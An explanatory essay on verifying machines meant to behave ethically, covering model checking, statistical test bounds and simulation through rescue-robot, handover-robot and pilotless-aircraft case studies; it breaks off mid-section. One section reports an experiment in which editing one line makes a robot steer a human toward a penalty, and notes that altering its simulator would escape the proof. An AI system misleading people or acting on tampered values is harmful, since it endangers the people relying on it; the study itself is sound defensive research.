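# Proof, statistics and simulation as tests of machines meant to behave ethically

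## What correctness can mean for a machine meant to act morally

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines whose decisions take account of right and wrong. Researchers have built care robots that weigh a patient's refusal against her health, controllers for pilotless aircraft that rank emergency plans by the principles they break, and programs that learn moral behaviour from rewards or examples. These systems, like language models that give moral advice, raise the question of how anyone would know that they behave as they should.

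Engineers have three ways to check whether a machine works correctly. They can prove mathematically that it meets a stated requirement, run it many times and count the failures, or simulate it. They developed these methods for things like brakes and autopilots, where people mostly agree about what counts as a failure. People agree much less about what counts as a moral failure, so it is harder to say what a proof, a clean test record or a good simulation establishes about an ethical machine.

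### Written rules and learned behaviour

*Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) summarises the philosopher James Moor's four categories of machines. An ethical-impact agent merely affects people, as an assembly-line robot does when it displaces a worker. An implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design, like an autopilot. An explicit ethical agent uses moral knowledge or rules to make decisions. A full ethical agent can make moral judgments and justify them, and so far only humans count as full agents. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) concentrate on explicit agents. They argue that such a machine cannot choose its own criteria of right and wrong, so the people who develop or deploy it have to make sure its reasoning is ethical.

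In the top-down approach to machine ethics, programmers write a moral theory or a professional code into the machine as rules. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns its ethics from data, for instance by reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Some systems combine the two. A language model trained to give moral advice is bottom-up, and it fits Moor's scheme awkwardly because it can write out moral reasons as an explicit agent would, but nobody can inspect it and find a list of principles.

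Engineers can check written rules by translating them into logic and reasoning about them. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that for a learned component, they would first need a symbolic description of what it had learned. In 2024, Dennis and Fisher still thought that formal verification of purely learned ethics might be out of reach, which would leave testing as the way to check it.

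### Verification and validation

Suppose someone sets an alarm clock to ring at seven every morning. That instruction is the specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Verification means checking whether the clock meets the specification, which a week of observation can establish reasonably well. Validation means checking whether the specification is the right one. If the owner wants to sleep in on Sundays, the specification is wrong, even though the clock rings at seven exactly as specified.

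*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* of ethical decision models (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) gives a moral case with the same structure. A care robot brings medicine to a competent adult patient, and she refuses it. The robot's rules derive a low, medium or high risk of harm from her mental condition and the severity of her illness. If the risk is low, the robot accepts the refusal. If it is medium, the robot tries again later, and if it is high, the robot tries again at once. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning that a statement such as "severity is high" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

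For verification, Dyoub and Lisi turned the twelve rules into a graph and searched it for missing links, contradictions, circular reasoning and redundant rules. They found none of these structural errors. For validation, they compared the rules with a reference model drawn up with medical experts. The rules failed this test because they omitted the long-term consequences of skipping the medicine, which the experts also considered. In the experts' model, a patient at low immediate risk but with serious long-term consequences should get a second visit, whereas the robot would have accepted her first refusal as final. Even after Dyoub and Lisi added the missing factor, one of two trial inferences was wrong because the rules supported "try again later" to degree 0.64, and the experts had asked for more than 0.7.

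It is a toy case, and only the risk module existed as working software. But it shows that a rule set can be free of logical faults and still leave out something morally important. It also shows that validation depends on the standard used. Here the standard was the experts' model, and the procedure included no check on the experts.

### Proof by search and proof by deduction

Model checking is the most widely used way to prove properties of machines meant to act morally. In a small invented example, a robot gives a patient her medicine, and its designers want it never to do so against her will.

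The starting point is a model, $M$, which is a simplified description of the robot and its surroundings with a finite number of states. Here the robot is idle, offering or giving, and the patient is willing or refusing, so there are six states. The model also has rules for moving between them. An idle robot makes an offer. An offering robot starts giving if the patient is willing at that moment, and otherwise goes back to idle. A giving robot either continues or finishes and goes idle. The patient may change her mind at any step.

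Next the designers write the requirement as a logical property, $\varphi$. Temporal logic has an operator for "always", usually written $\mathbf{G}$, which means "in every state along the run". The requirement becomes

$$\varphi = \mathbf{G}\,\neg(\text{refusing} \wedge \text{giving})$$

or in words: it is always the case that the patient is not refusing while the robot is giving. The model checker, a program, starts from every permitted initial state, follows every permitted move, and continues until it finds no new states. If no run breaks the property, then $M \models \varphi$, which reads "$M$ satisfies $\varphi$". This is a much stronger result than a test can deliver, since it covers every possible run of the model and not a sample of them.

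In this case the property fails, and the checker prints a counterexample, a particular run that breaks it. The robot is idle and the patient willing; the robot offers and the patient is still willing; the robot starts giving and in that same step the patient changes her mind. What to do about a counterexample is a matter of judgment. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, who checked a robot that hands objects to a co-worker, note that the fault may lie in the design, in the model of it or in the property. Here the property asks too much, because no robot can react to a refusal before it happens. A more sensible version says that whenever the patient refuses, the robot is not giving one step later:

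$$\varphi' = \mathbf{G}\,(\text{refusing} \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,\neg\text{giving})$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next step". The original robot fails this too, since it may carry on regardless. If the designers change its rule so that it carries on only while the patient is willing, $\varphi'$ holds in every run. Whether a delay of one step is morally tolerable is another question, and the search has no bearing on it. (It presumably depends on whether a step lasts a tenth of a second or a minute.)

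Six states are easy to search, but every added variable multiplies the number of states, and this "state explosion" can make an exhaustive search slow or impossible.

Deductive proof, or theorem proving, avoids listing states. The designers describe the system by a set of axioms, $\psi_S$, and derive the property from them by logical steps that a computer checks: $\vdash \psi_S \Rightarrow \varphi$. The repaired robot's movement rules imply that it is giving at the next step only if the patient is willing now. So if she is refusing now, it is not giving at the next step, which completes the proof. The same argument would work with a thousand patients or infinitely many states. However, a person or program has to find the proof, and a failed attempt is less informative than a counterexample, because the property may be false or the proof may just be hard to find.

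Theorem provers can also work with languages made for norms, such as deontic logic, which adds operators for obligation, permission and prohibition. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Priya and Rao, who combined these operators with temporal ones and used automated theorem proving to check properties such as fairness in a loan-prediction system and in COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

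Either kind of proof applies only to the model or the axioms, and only to the property someone wrote down. Tolmeijer and colleagues observe that the approach assumes a correct and widely accepted specification already exists.

### What a clean test record supports

Where proof is impractical, engineers run the machine and count. The simplest case is a machine that passes every trial. Let $p$ be its failure rate, the probability of a wrong outcome on any one trial. It passes one trial with probability $1-p$ and $n$ independent trials with probability $(1-p)^n$. The question is how large $p$ could be before a clean record became surprising, where "surprising" means less than 5% likely. Setting the probability to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

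$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is $p \approx 3/n$. Three hundred clean trials therefore support a failure rate of at most about 1%, and supporting a rate of at most one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that never appeared in a drug's trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

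The 95% means that a machine with a failure rate worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every trial, as Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. People often misread it as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below the bound. To get a probability for the failure rate itself, an assessor needs a Bayesian calculation, which starts from beliefs held before the test.

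The derivation assumes that the trials are independent, but failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao use a formula that adds $\lambda$, the probability that one failure is followed by another. If the true failure rate is 1% and the trials are independent, a machine passes all 300 trials about 5% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the same machine passes them all about 73% of the time, and it would take nearly 3,000 clean trials to support the original claim. At $\lambda = 1$, any number of clean trials gives only as much evidence as one. Moral test sets seem especially prone to this problem, since 300 rewordings of one dilemma about a lying patient give an amount of evidence much closer to that of one trial than of 300 independent ones.

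The test conditions also have to match the conditions of use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with made-up figures for an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, and 86% on a test set of 100 cats and 900 dogs. Both figures are correct, but in a country with about four cats to every three dogs the accuracy in use would be 90.7%. For a care robot, the equivalent of the cat-to-dog ratio is the mix of patients, including how many are confused, frightened or angry, and testers may have little idea what that mix will be.

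Finally, a test needs some way to decide whether each outcome was correct, which software testers call an oracle. An oracle that counts only physical injuries, for example, will pass a robot that lies to patients to get them to take their tablets. If an oracle detects only half of the real failures, 300 clean trials bound the rate of *detected* failures at 1%, but the true rate could be 2%. If it has exactly the same blind spots as the machine, it detects none of the failures, and the clean trials put no bound on the true rate. Medical studies have the same problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a report of no adverse events to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for them.

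### Simulators outside and inside the machine

"Simulation" refers to two different things in this field. In one, engineers test the machine in an artificial world they have built. Webster and colleagues ran their handover robot's real code with a simulated human partner and used automatic checkers to detect broken requirements. Such a simulator can represent physical detail that a model checker's finite states leave out, but it only samples the possible runs. Experiments with a real robot are more realistic still, but cost and safety limit how many can be run. Webster and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off between realism and coverage.

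A simulator can also be a working part of the machine. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) describes a robot by Vanderelst and Winfield with a "consequence engine", which contains a model of the world and of the robot itself. Every few seconds the engine predicts what the robot's planned action would lead to and scores the result, with harm to a human scoring worst. If the predicted result is bad enough, the engine interrupts the plan and sets a new goal.

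Any simulator differs somewhat from the world. In a test simulator, this simulation gap can give engineers false confidence in a machine, while in an internal one it can make the machine do the wrong thing. For example, a robot that underestimates a person's walking speed will arrive too late, even if its values are good. The scoring is also a weak point. Nallur remarks that a small coding mistake, even a typo that still runs, could reverse the robot's priorities.

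### When people dispute the oracle

Tolmeijer and colleagues explain why moral machines are harder to evaluate than machines that recognize objects. A tester can check whether a photograph shows a giraffe, but philosophers disagree about whether objective moral facts exist, and even those who believe in them admit that they are harder to identify. A tester still needs a standard for correct answers, and Tolmeijer and colleagues consider three possible sources. Ordinary people's opinions vary between cultures, and even widely shared opinions can be wrong, as when much of the world agreed that slavery was acceptable. Experts in ethics are sometimes deeply divided. The law does not cover most of daily life, and it permits lying in most contexts.

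In one proposal, the ethical Turing test, a machine and an ethicist resolve the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if its choices are similar enough to the ethicist's. Charisi and colleagues expect the test to inherit all the old objections to Turing's original. Its results also clearly depend on the judge. If a panel of ethicists objected to none of a machine's decisions in three hundred trials, that would support the claim that the same panel would object to at most about 1% of its decisions, but this is a claim about agreement with the panel. A proof depends in the same way on the judgments written into $\varphi$, and a consequence engine on those behind its scores.

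How much this matters in practice is debatable. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn against exaggerating it, because runaway trolleys are rare and people largely agree about ordinary conduct, so a machine restricted to mundane tasks may seldom face a real dispute. Their argument seems right about disagreement but weaker about omissions from the rules. A patient refusing her tablets is a very ordinary case in medical ethics, yet the first set of rules in Dyoub and Lisi's example still lacked something the experts wanted.

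Dennis and Fisher respond by proving narrower properties, since nobody can formalise "always does the right thing". They check whether the machine implements its chosen theory correctly, for instance by always taking the option that the theory ranks as least bad. They also pick scenarios in which they have settled on the right action and check that the machine selects it. They acknowledge that the first kind of check is limited. In one of their own studies, the proof showed that the program followed its ranking of rules, but not whether the ranking matched what the people concerned valued.

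### How researchers have evaluated ethical machines

Most of the early work did not reach these problems. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines and found that over half had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked scenarios or a remark that the results looked reasonable. The rest were evaluated about equally often by tests and by formal proofs. Only about a tenth of the machines relied purely on learning.

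The most popular method in Nallur's survey was to simulate a moral dilemma and see what the machine did. He lists four common ones: the runaway trolley, a robot deciding whether to enter a burning room to save an object, a robot unsure whether baking a cake or killing someone is the ethical choice, and a care robot that could lie to a patient for her own good. Nallur defends the practice as the best available without agreed test cases, but it provides very weak statistical evidence. A machine that passed all four could still, at 95% confidence, have a failure rate of up to 53%, and even that figure assumes the four are a random sample of the situations the machine will meet, which they plainly are not. Of the ten implementations Nallur compares in detail, three had user studies.

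Later research on reinforcement learning has some of the same weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviewed several dozen papers and found that few research teams shared a test setting. The settings included grid worlds with forbidden squares and a "vegan" version of the video game Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts counts as unethical. In most of the papers, the researchers did not state explicitly which ethics they meant to implement, so a reader has no specification to verify the program against. Researchers generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, which can show that the added component changes behaviour but gives no reason to prefer one moral theory to another.

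## A rescue robot tested, simulated and proved

Researchers examined one early ethical robot far more thoroughly than most of the machines in those surveys. For *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small wheeled robot that would leave its route to keep a second robot, standing in for a human, from falling into a hole. They ran it in an arena and counted the rescues. Two verification specialists then joined the project and rebuilt the robot's decision-making as a program that a model checker could search. The proofs succeeded, but the success rates calculated for the program differed greatly from those of the physical robot.

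### How the engine chooses

The robot has an ordinary controller that could drive it unaided. A consequence engine, the kind of internal simulator described in the previous section, runs alongside the controller. It predicts the result of each action open to the robot and scores the danger to the robot and to the human separately. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision and 10 means a fall into the hole. A short piece of logic compares the scores and passes the result to the controller. Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* describes the engine as a "governor" that blocks bad actions and leaves the controller to choose among the rest.

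Winfield and colleagues give an example in which a robot and a human are both approaching the hole, and the robot has four possible actions.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls |

Under the rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine outputs the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it outputs the action or actions with the lowest danger score for the human. Here the human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot takes the action that scores 4, moving ahead right, and bumps into her. Two other actions would have posed no danger to the robot, but the engine ignores the robot's scores when the human's differ. If the human were well away from both the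 hole and the robot, all her scores would be equal. Moving ahead right would no longer cause a collision, so the engine would output every action except "ahead", which would still take the robot into the hole.

The robot's moral rules are in those few lines and three numbers. Under them, a collision is less bad than a fall, and any gain in the human's safety outweighs any loss to the robot. A person's refusal to be bumped would not affect the scores. Winfield and colleagues note the resemblance to Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. They do not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* classes the robot's ethics as consequentialist, meaning that the robot judges actions by their results.

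### Thirty-three runs with two people in danger

In the physical trials, a second robot, H, stood in for the human. H drove straight ahead and could not detect the hole, a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. But it did swerve around obstacles, so the ethical robot could save it by getting in its way. Every half-second the engine simulated about thirty possible destinations, looking ten seconds ahead. To rank that many options, the researchers replaced the if-then rule with a weighted score that combined a pull towards the ethical robot's goal with a stronger pull towards any robot in danger.

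The robot always avoided the hole when it was alone, and it rescued H every time H was present. Winfield and colleagues do not report the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Ten runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and thirty with a rate of up to about 10%.

The researchers then added a second stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, the robot saved one of the two 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times (Winfield 2014, *Towards an Ethical Robot*, a blog post with the same title as the paper).

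It saved at least one, then, in 19 runs out of 33, or about 58%. To see what this implies about the underlying rate $p$, suppose for a moment that $p$ is known. The observed share $\hat p$ would vary around $p$ with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and it would fall within 1.96 standard deviations of $p$ about 95% of the time. A 95% interval consists of every value of $p$ that the observed share does not rule out in this way:

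$$|\hat p - p| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $\hat p = 19/33$ and $n = 33$, solving for $p$ gives a range from about 41% to 73%, so the trial doesn't show whether the robot saves someone more than half the time. The same calculation for saving both gives 3% to 24%.

Even that range applies only to repeats of the same setup, with the same arena and starting points and two victims deliberately placed in equal danger. The researchers attribute the rescues to small random differences in position and starting time, which sometimes led the engine to register one danger before the other. The robot would probably do better if most emergencies put one victim in more danger than the other, but the 33 runs don't show how unequal the danger is in real emergencies.

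Winfield found the cause of the 14 failures in the videos. The robot had time to save one of the two, but it would start towards one, turn towards the other and reach neither in time. He calls this dithering. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, trace it to the robot's lack of lasting memory, since each cycle of the engine starts from scratch. This helped in the trial with one human. The engine assumes that H will continue in a straight line at its present speed, which is not quite true, and frequent restarts correct the error as the robot gets closer. Restarting therefore narrows the simulation gap, but it also lets the robot abandon a rescue halfway. The researchers say that making the robot remember its first decision and stick to it would be "just as bad", presumably because the first danger it detects may not be the most important one.

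The oracle in this experiment requires some judgment. Anyone can see whether H enters the hole, but someone has to decide that a run with one rescue and one fall counts as a success. The researchers also declined to program a rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. Without such a rule, the trial could measure how often the robot saved someone but not whether it saved the right one.

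### The same rescue on a grid

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine and its surroundings in Java. To keep the number of states finite, they replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid. The hole is in the centre, and the robot and two humans, H1 and H2, start in a column along one side. At each step the robot can move to any square, and each human has a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The prototype took less than a week to build. Their model checker searches the possible executions of the program itself, so they did not need a separate model of the decision-making code, although the grid is still a model of the arena.

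They also changed how the engine ranks actions. It works through a list of parties in order of priority, with humans first and the robot second. It keeps the actions with the lowest total danger for humans, and from those it keeps the ones with the lowest danger for the robot. If several actions remain, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal. In the earlier example this again selects "ahead right". Unlike the if-then rule, the new procedure favours the robot's safety when two actions protect the human equally well.

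Dennis and colleagues proved that the robot always reaches its goal. They could not prove that no human ever falls, because H2 falls in some runs. In these runs, H2 is one step from the hole, and the hole lies directly between H2 and the robot. The robot moves in straight lines, so it would fall in before reaching H2, and no choice available at that moment would save H2. So they proved instead that whenever H1 is in danger and the robot has a safe path to H1, H1 never falls.

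They proved the same property for H2, which seems surprising. If both humans step towards the hole at once and the robot can reach either, it can save only one, so one of the two guarantees should fail. But this situation never arises on the grid. The robot's first move always takes it to the same far corner, because that is the safe square nearest its goal. After that, whenever both humans are in danger, the hole blocks the way to H2. Dennis and colleagues point out that the result would have been different if the robot had chosen at random among equally good squares. The guarantee for H2 therefore holds partly because the robot has moved to where it cannot help H2. The specification allows this because it requires the robot to save anyone it can reach, but not to stay within reach of anyone.

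They then exported the program to a probabilistic model checker, which calculates how likely an outcome is across all possible runs. H1 never falls, and H2 falls with probability 23/32 (0.71875).

This figure has no sampling error, but it does not describe the physical robot. On the grid, the robot always saves at least one human and saves both about 28% of the time. In the arena, it saved at least one in 58% of runs and both in 9%. Both grid figures fall outside the ranges calculated above from the 33 runs, so bad luck in the arena is unlikely to explain the difference. Dennis and colleagues attribute it mainly to the crude grid, where the robot can get anywhere in one step. The humans on the grid also move or wait at random, whereas in the arena H and H2 drove steadily towards the hole, and small differences in their timing and direction decided the outcome.

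The robot on the grid also cannot turn back halfway through a move, because it completes every move in a single step. Even an exhaustive search of the grid could not have found the dithering that caused the 14 failures in the arena.

### The engine checked by itself

Dennis and colleagues also verified the engine with no hole, grid or moving humans at all. They gave it four abstract actions, $a_1$ to $a_4$. Any action could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human falls, the robot falls, the human is in a collision, the robot is in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and $16^4 = 65{,}536$ for the four together, and the model checker covered them all. One property they proved was

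$$\mathbf{G}\,\big(\text{selected}(a_1) \wedge \text{falls}(a_1) \rightarrow \text{falls}(a_2) \wedge \text{falls}(a_3) \wedge \text{falls}(a_4)\big)$$

where $\text{falls}(a)$ means that the engine predicts a human fall if the robot takes action $a$. In words, the engine selects an action that lets the human fall only if every other action would do so too. They proved a similar property for falls by the robot: the engine accepts one only if each alternative involves a fall by the robot or some harm to the human.

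The first property holds because a fall scores 10 and a collision 4. An action in which the human does not fall can therefore score at most 4 for the human, so it always beats one in which the human falls.

This result is more useful than the grid proofs in one respect, because it holds whatever the simulator predicts and so would apply just as well to a robot in a hospital corridor. However, the predictions may be wrong. For example, an engine with this property will still let someone drown if its simulator does not model water.

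The proof also depends on the number of people in the test environment. Dennis and colleagues add up the scores when an action affects several humans, to minimise the number harmed, but in the isolated test an action could cause at most one human collision. With the published scores, three collisions total 12 and one fall totals 10, so an engine choosing between them would let one person fall into the hole to avoid bumping three others, and the property would be false.

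Dennis and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Because humans always come first, the engine cannot represent a rule that lets a robot come slightly too close to someone to avoid its own destruction. It treats an outcome as equally bad in every context. It looks only one action ahead, so it may choose a harmless move that leaves it with only bad options. It also uses whatever priorities people give it.

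### Fetzer's objection

Computer scientists had an older dispute about whether proofs like these can apply to a physical machine at all. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that the idea rests on an ambiguity between an algorithm, which is a logical structure that mathematicians can prove things about, and a running program, which causes events in a physical device. He held that nobody can prove by deduction alone what a physical device will do. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), quotes his reason: computers are "complex causal systems" whose behaviour people can know only with the uncertainty of all empirical knowledge. Fetzer concluded that pursuing guarantees would do more harm than good, since none were possible.

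The article caused an uproar. Three of the critics Barwise discusses, Bevier, Smith and Young, replied that the gap between a physical logic gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter, and that Fetzer's reasoning would make physical science impossible too. Barwise, a logician, agreed with Fetzer that a theorem is about a model, and he accused people on both sides of a "Fallacy of Identification", mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it represents. But he thought proving things about models was normal in applied mathematics, and that models of computers are better than most.

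Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, argues that the objection works only against someone who thinks proof makes testing unnecessary. He gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's hardware) whose functions all have proofs. Its developers still test the parts that the proof assumes, its speed, and whether its interface is the one they intended. Paulson also warns against relying on tests alone. After a short drive, a motorist can judge fairly well how a car will handle a steep hill, but software that has worked perfectly may fail on one unusual input.

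These replies seem right about computers, and there is no sign that the rescue program ran differently from what its proof described. The problem was the model of the world outside the computer. Barwise had predicted this, because he thought that modelling a computer was easy compared with modelling its surroundings and users, and that many so-called program bugs are really situations the designers never anticipated. Fetzer's objection is therefore weak against the proof about the isolated engine, which establishes only that the program ranks predictions in a certain order. It is much stronger against the claim that the robot saves anyone it can reach, since that depends on how fast robots and people move.

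### Making the methods agree

Webster and colleagues address this problem by applying proof, simulation and physical experiment to the same requirement and treating every disagreement as a sign that something needs fixing. They tried this on the handover robot from the previous section, which releases an object once its sensors indicate that the co-worker is looking at it, is pulling on it and has a hand in the right place. The stricter of their two requirements was that at least 95% of handovers should succeed.

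At first the three methods produced different success rates. The probabilistic model checker calculated a rate of almost 100%. In 100 simulations the robot succeeded 80 times and failed mostly because it dropped the object, which the formal model did not allow for. In 100 trials with ten volunteers, it succeeded 88 times. After the researchers used the failure rates from these trials to correct the simulator, the simulated robot succeeded in 439 of 500 runs, or 87.8%.

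The formal model took longer to fix. More accurate sensor rates hardly changed its result, because the modelled robot could keep taking readings until it got a good one. When the researchers allowed only one reading per handover, the success rate fell to 90.0%. Adding dropped objects lowered it to 88.2%, and adding a rare software crash lowered it to 88.0%. By then the three methods agreed to within a fraction of a percentage point.

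This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the model's final figure is in effect the product of four probabilities: that the robot keeps its grip, that the pressure sensor works, that the location sensor works and that the software does not crash.

$$0.98 \times 0.929 \times 0.969 \times 0.998 \approx 0.880$$

The first three numbers come from the trials with volunteers, so their product is naturally close to the success rate in those trials. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the close match overstates their simulator's accuracy. Almost all the evidence that the robot misses the 95% target comes from the volunteer trials. If those trials were independent, 88 successes in 100 give a range of about 80% to 93% for the success rate.

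The disagreements were more informative than the final agreement because they exposed the missing grip failures and the unrealistic sensor readings. The simulator also revealed the software crash, which occurred once in 500 runs. A series of 100 physical trials would miss a fault that rare about 82% of the time.

The rescue robot would have been a good candidate for the same treatment. Dennis and colleagues mention using the verified engine to control physical robots as future work. To match the arena, they would have had to limit the grid robot's speed and let it change course on the way. A model checker might then have reported the dithering as a counterexample. But this kind of correction helps only with facts. Even if all three methods gave the same figure for how often H2 falls, each would still have relied on the scores of 0, 4 and 10 without testing them.

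### Changing one line

Those scores are also easy to tamper with. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) used the same basic design in two 60-centimetre humanoid robots. One played a human who had to walk to one of two buttons without knowing which brought a reward and which brought a penalty. The other played her assistant, which did know. The assistant could do nothing, walk to either button or point to either button, and its designers assumed that the human would go wherever it pointed.

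About once a second the assistant predicted where both robots would end up after each of its five possible actions. It then rated each outcome for each robot with the formula

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

where $d$ is that robot's final distance in metres from the wrong button. The value is about 0.08 for a robot standing on the wrong button and almost 1 for a robot a metre away from it. The assistant then carried out the action with the highest overall value, provided that the best and worst actions differed by more than 0.2.

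The researchers tried three versions of the line of code that set the overall value. When the value was the human's $q$, the assistant behaved helpfully. If she headed for the wrong button, doing nothing was worth about 0.08 and pointing to the correct button was worth almost 1, so the assistant pointed and she changed direction. When the value was the assistant's own $q$, it became competitive and walked to the correct button itself, even if that blocked her way. When the value was *minus* the human's $q$, it became aggressive. It left her alone if she was heading for the wrong button and pointed her to the wrong one if she was heading for the right one.

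Vanderelst and Winfield call this result "hardly surprising", because a robot needs the same ability to predict people's behaviour whether it is to help or harm them. They warn that a manufacturer could make subtler changes for profit, a user could choose bad settings, or a hacker could alter the rules for a whole fleet of driverless cars. They consider encrypting the rules, or having the robot confirm them with a secure server and run without explicit ethics if the check fails, but doubt that either would stop a determined attacker. They end by questioning whether safety-critical robots should make ethical decisions at all. Winfield repeated the warning in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), where he described ethical rules that occupy a few lines of code as a single point of vulnerability.

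The proof applies to only one version of the engine's code. If someone reversed the scores in the engine that Dennis and colleagues verified, the theorem would no longer describe the program in the robot. Rerunning the check on the altered program would produce a counterexample, because the engine would select a fall when a safe action was available. The proof can therefore protect people from this kind of tampering, provided that somebody repeats it on the software the robot is actually running. It would not catch someone who left the engine alone and altered the simulator to report falls as safe. It also would not help against a manufacturer who changed both the engine and the specification, since a model checker could verify just as rigorously that an aggressive robot always picks the worst outcome for the human.

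The engine's ethics fits into a few lines, which makes it easy for an attacker to corrupt but also allowed a model checker to cover every combination of outcomes. If a robot's treatment of people depended on thousands of lines of code, or on something it had learned from examples, it might be harder to reverse with a single edit, but it would also be much harder to check.

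## Model checking the ethical choices of an aircraft and a humanoid robot

The rescue robot's engine had to rank only two kinds of harm, a collision and a fall. A pilotless aircraft that is low on fuel may have to choose whether to come down on power lines, a public road or a field full of people. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that makes such choices from a ranked list of principles, and uses model checking to show that the program keeps to the ranking.

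### An aircraft that has run out of approved plans

The program does no ethical reasoning on an ordinary flight. *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, an earlier conference paper on the same work by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, explains that the program's everyday plans already comply with the Rules of the Air, the code that human pilots follow, and treats those plans as ethical by default. The ethical part takes over when none of these plans fits the situation, or when the aircraft has tried one and it isn't working. The program then requests new plans from a separate route planner. The planner lists the principles each plan might violate, and the program chooses the least bad plan.

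Earlier "ethical governors", such as the one Ronald Arkin and colleagues designed for military drones, vetoed any plan that broke a rule. But an aircraft that has to land may find that every available plan breaks one, so Dennis and colleagues let the program violate a principle when it has no better option.

An ethical policy here is a finite list of principles ranked by how bad it is to violate each, with ties allowed. In the aircraft's general policy, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Each phase of flight has its own list of concrete principles, such as "do not collide with people", each with a numbered rank, where a higher number means a worse violation.

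To compare two plans, the program finds the highest rank at which they violate different numbers of principles, and it prefers the plan with fewer violations at that rank. If $n_k(p)$ is the number of rank-$k$ principles that plan $p$ violates, then

$$p \succ q \quad \text{if} \quad n_k(p) < n_k(q), \quad \text{where } k = \max\{\,j : n_j(p) \neq n_j(q)\,\}$$

and $p \succ q$ means that $p$ is more ethical than $q$. If the numbers match at every rank, the two plans are equally ethical.

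The researchers based their test emergencies on discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In one, the aircraft receives a low-fuel warning and has up to four places to land. A cross in the table marks a principle that landing at a given site might violate, and the number in brackets is the principle's rank.

| Landing site | People (5) | Critical infrastructure (4) | Objects on the ground (3) | Low-flying rule (2) | Own aircraft (1) |
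|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty field | | | | | |
| Empty public road | | × | | × | |
| Field with power lines | | × | × | × | × |
| Field with people | × | | | × | |

Dennis and Fisher's 2024 account of the example includes an empty field. Landing there violates nothing, so the aircraft chooses it whenever it is available. Otherwise, the aircraft first rules out the field with people, the only site with a violation at rank 5. The road and the power-line field each have one violation at rank 4. At rank 3, the power-line field has one violation and the road has none, so the aircraft lands on the road.

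That result depends on the detailed list. The 2024 account uses only the four general principles, under which the road and the power-line field tie because each violates only "do not damage property". The two lists also rank damage to the aircraft differently. In the general policy it is worse than damage to property, but in the detailed list it ranks lowest.

Because the rule counts violations, the way designers divide the principles can also change the choice. Suppose they split "critical infrastructure" into two rank-4 principles, one for roads and one for traffic signals. Landing on the road might then violate both, in which case the aircraft would choose the power lines. Dennis and Fisher (2018) raise a version of this problem in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. They note that the program treats collisions with people and collisions with aircraft separately,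 although both concern safety, and that researchers have no good account of what should count as a single ethical feature.

The program also does not account for how serious a violation is or how many people it affects. A field with one person at its far edge gets the same labels as a field with a crowd in the middle, and the aircraft would risk cutting off a town's electricity to avoid either. A human pilot would presumably consider how likely each option was to cause harm.

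### What the aircraft proof covers

For the conference paper, the researchers ran the model checker on a different emergency, in which another aircraft approaches head-on. The pilotless aircraft turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the intruder keeps coming. The planner then offers three plans. A left turn breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2). A return to base risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4). An emergency landing risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4) or objects on the ground (rank 3), and breaks the low-flying rule (rank 2). The aircraft tries the left turn and, if the intruder matches its turn again, returns to base.

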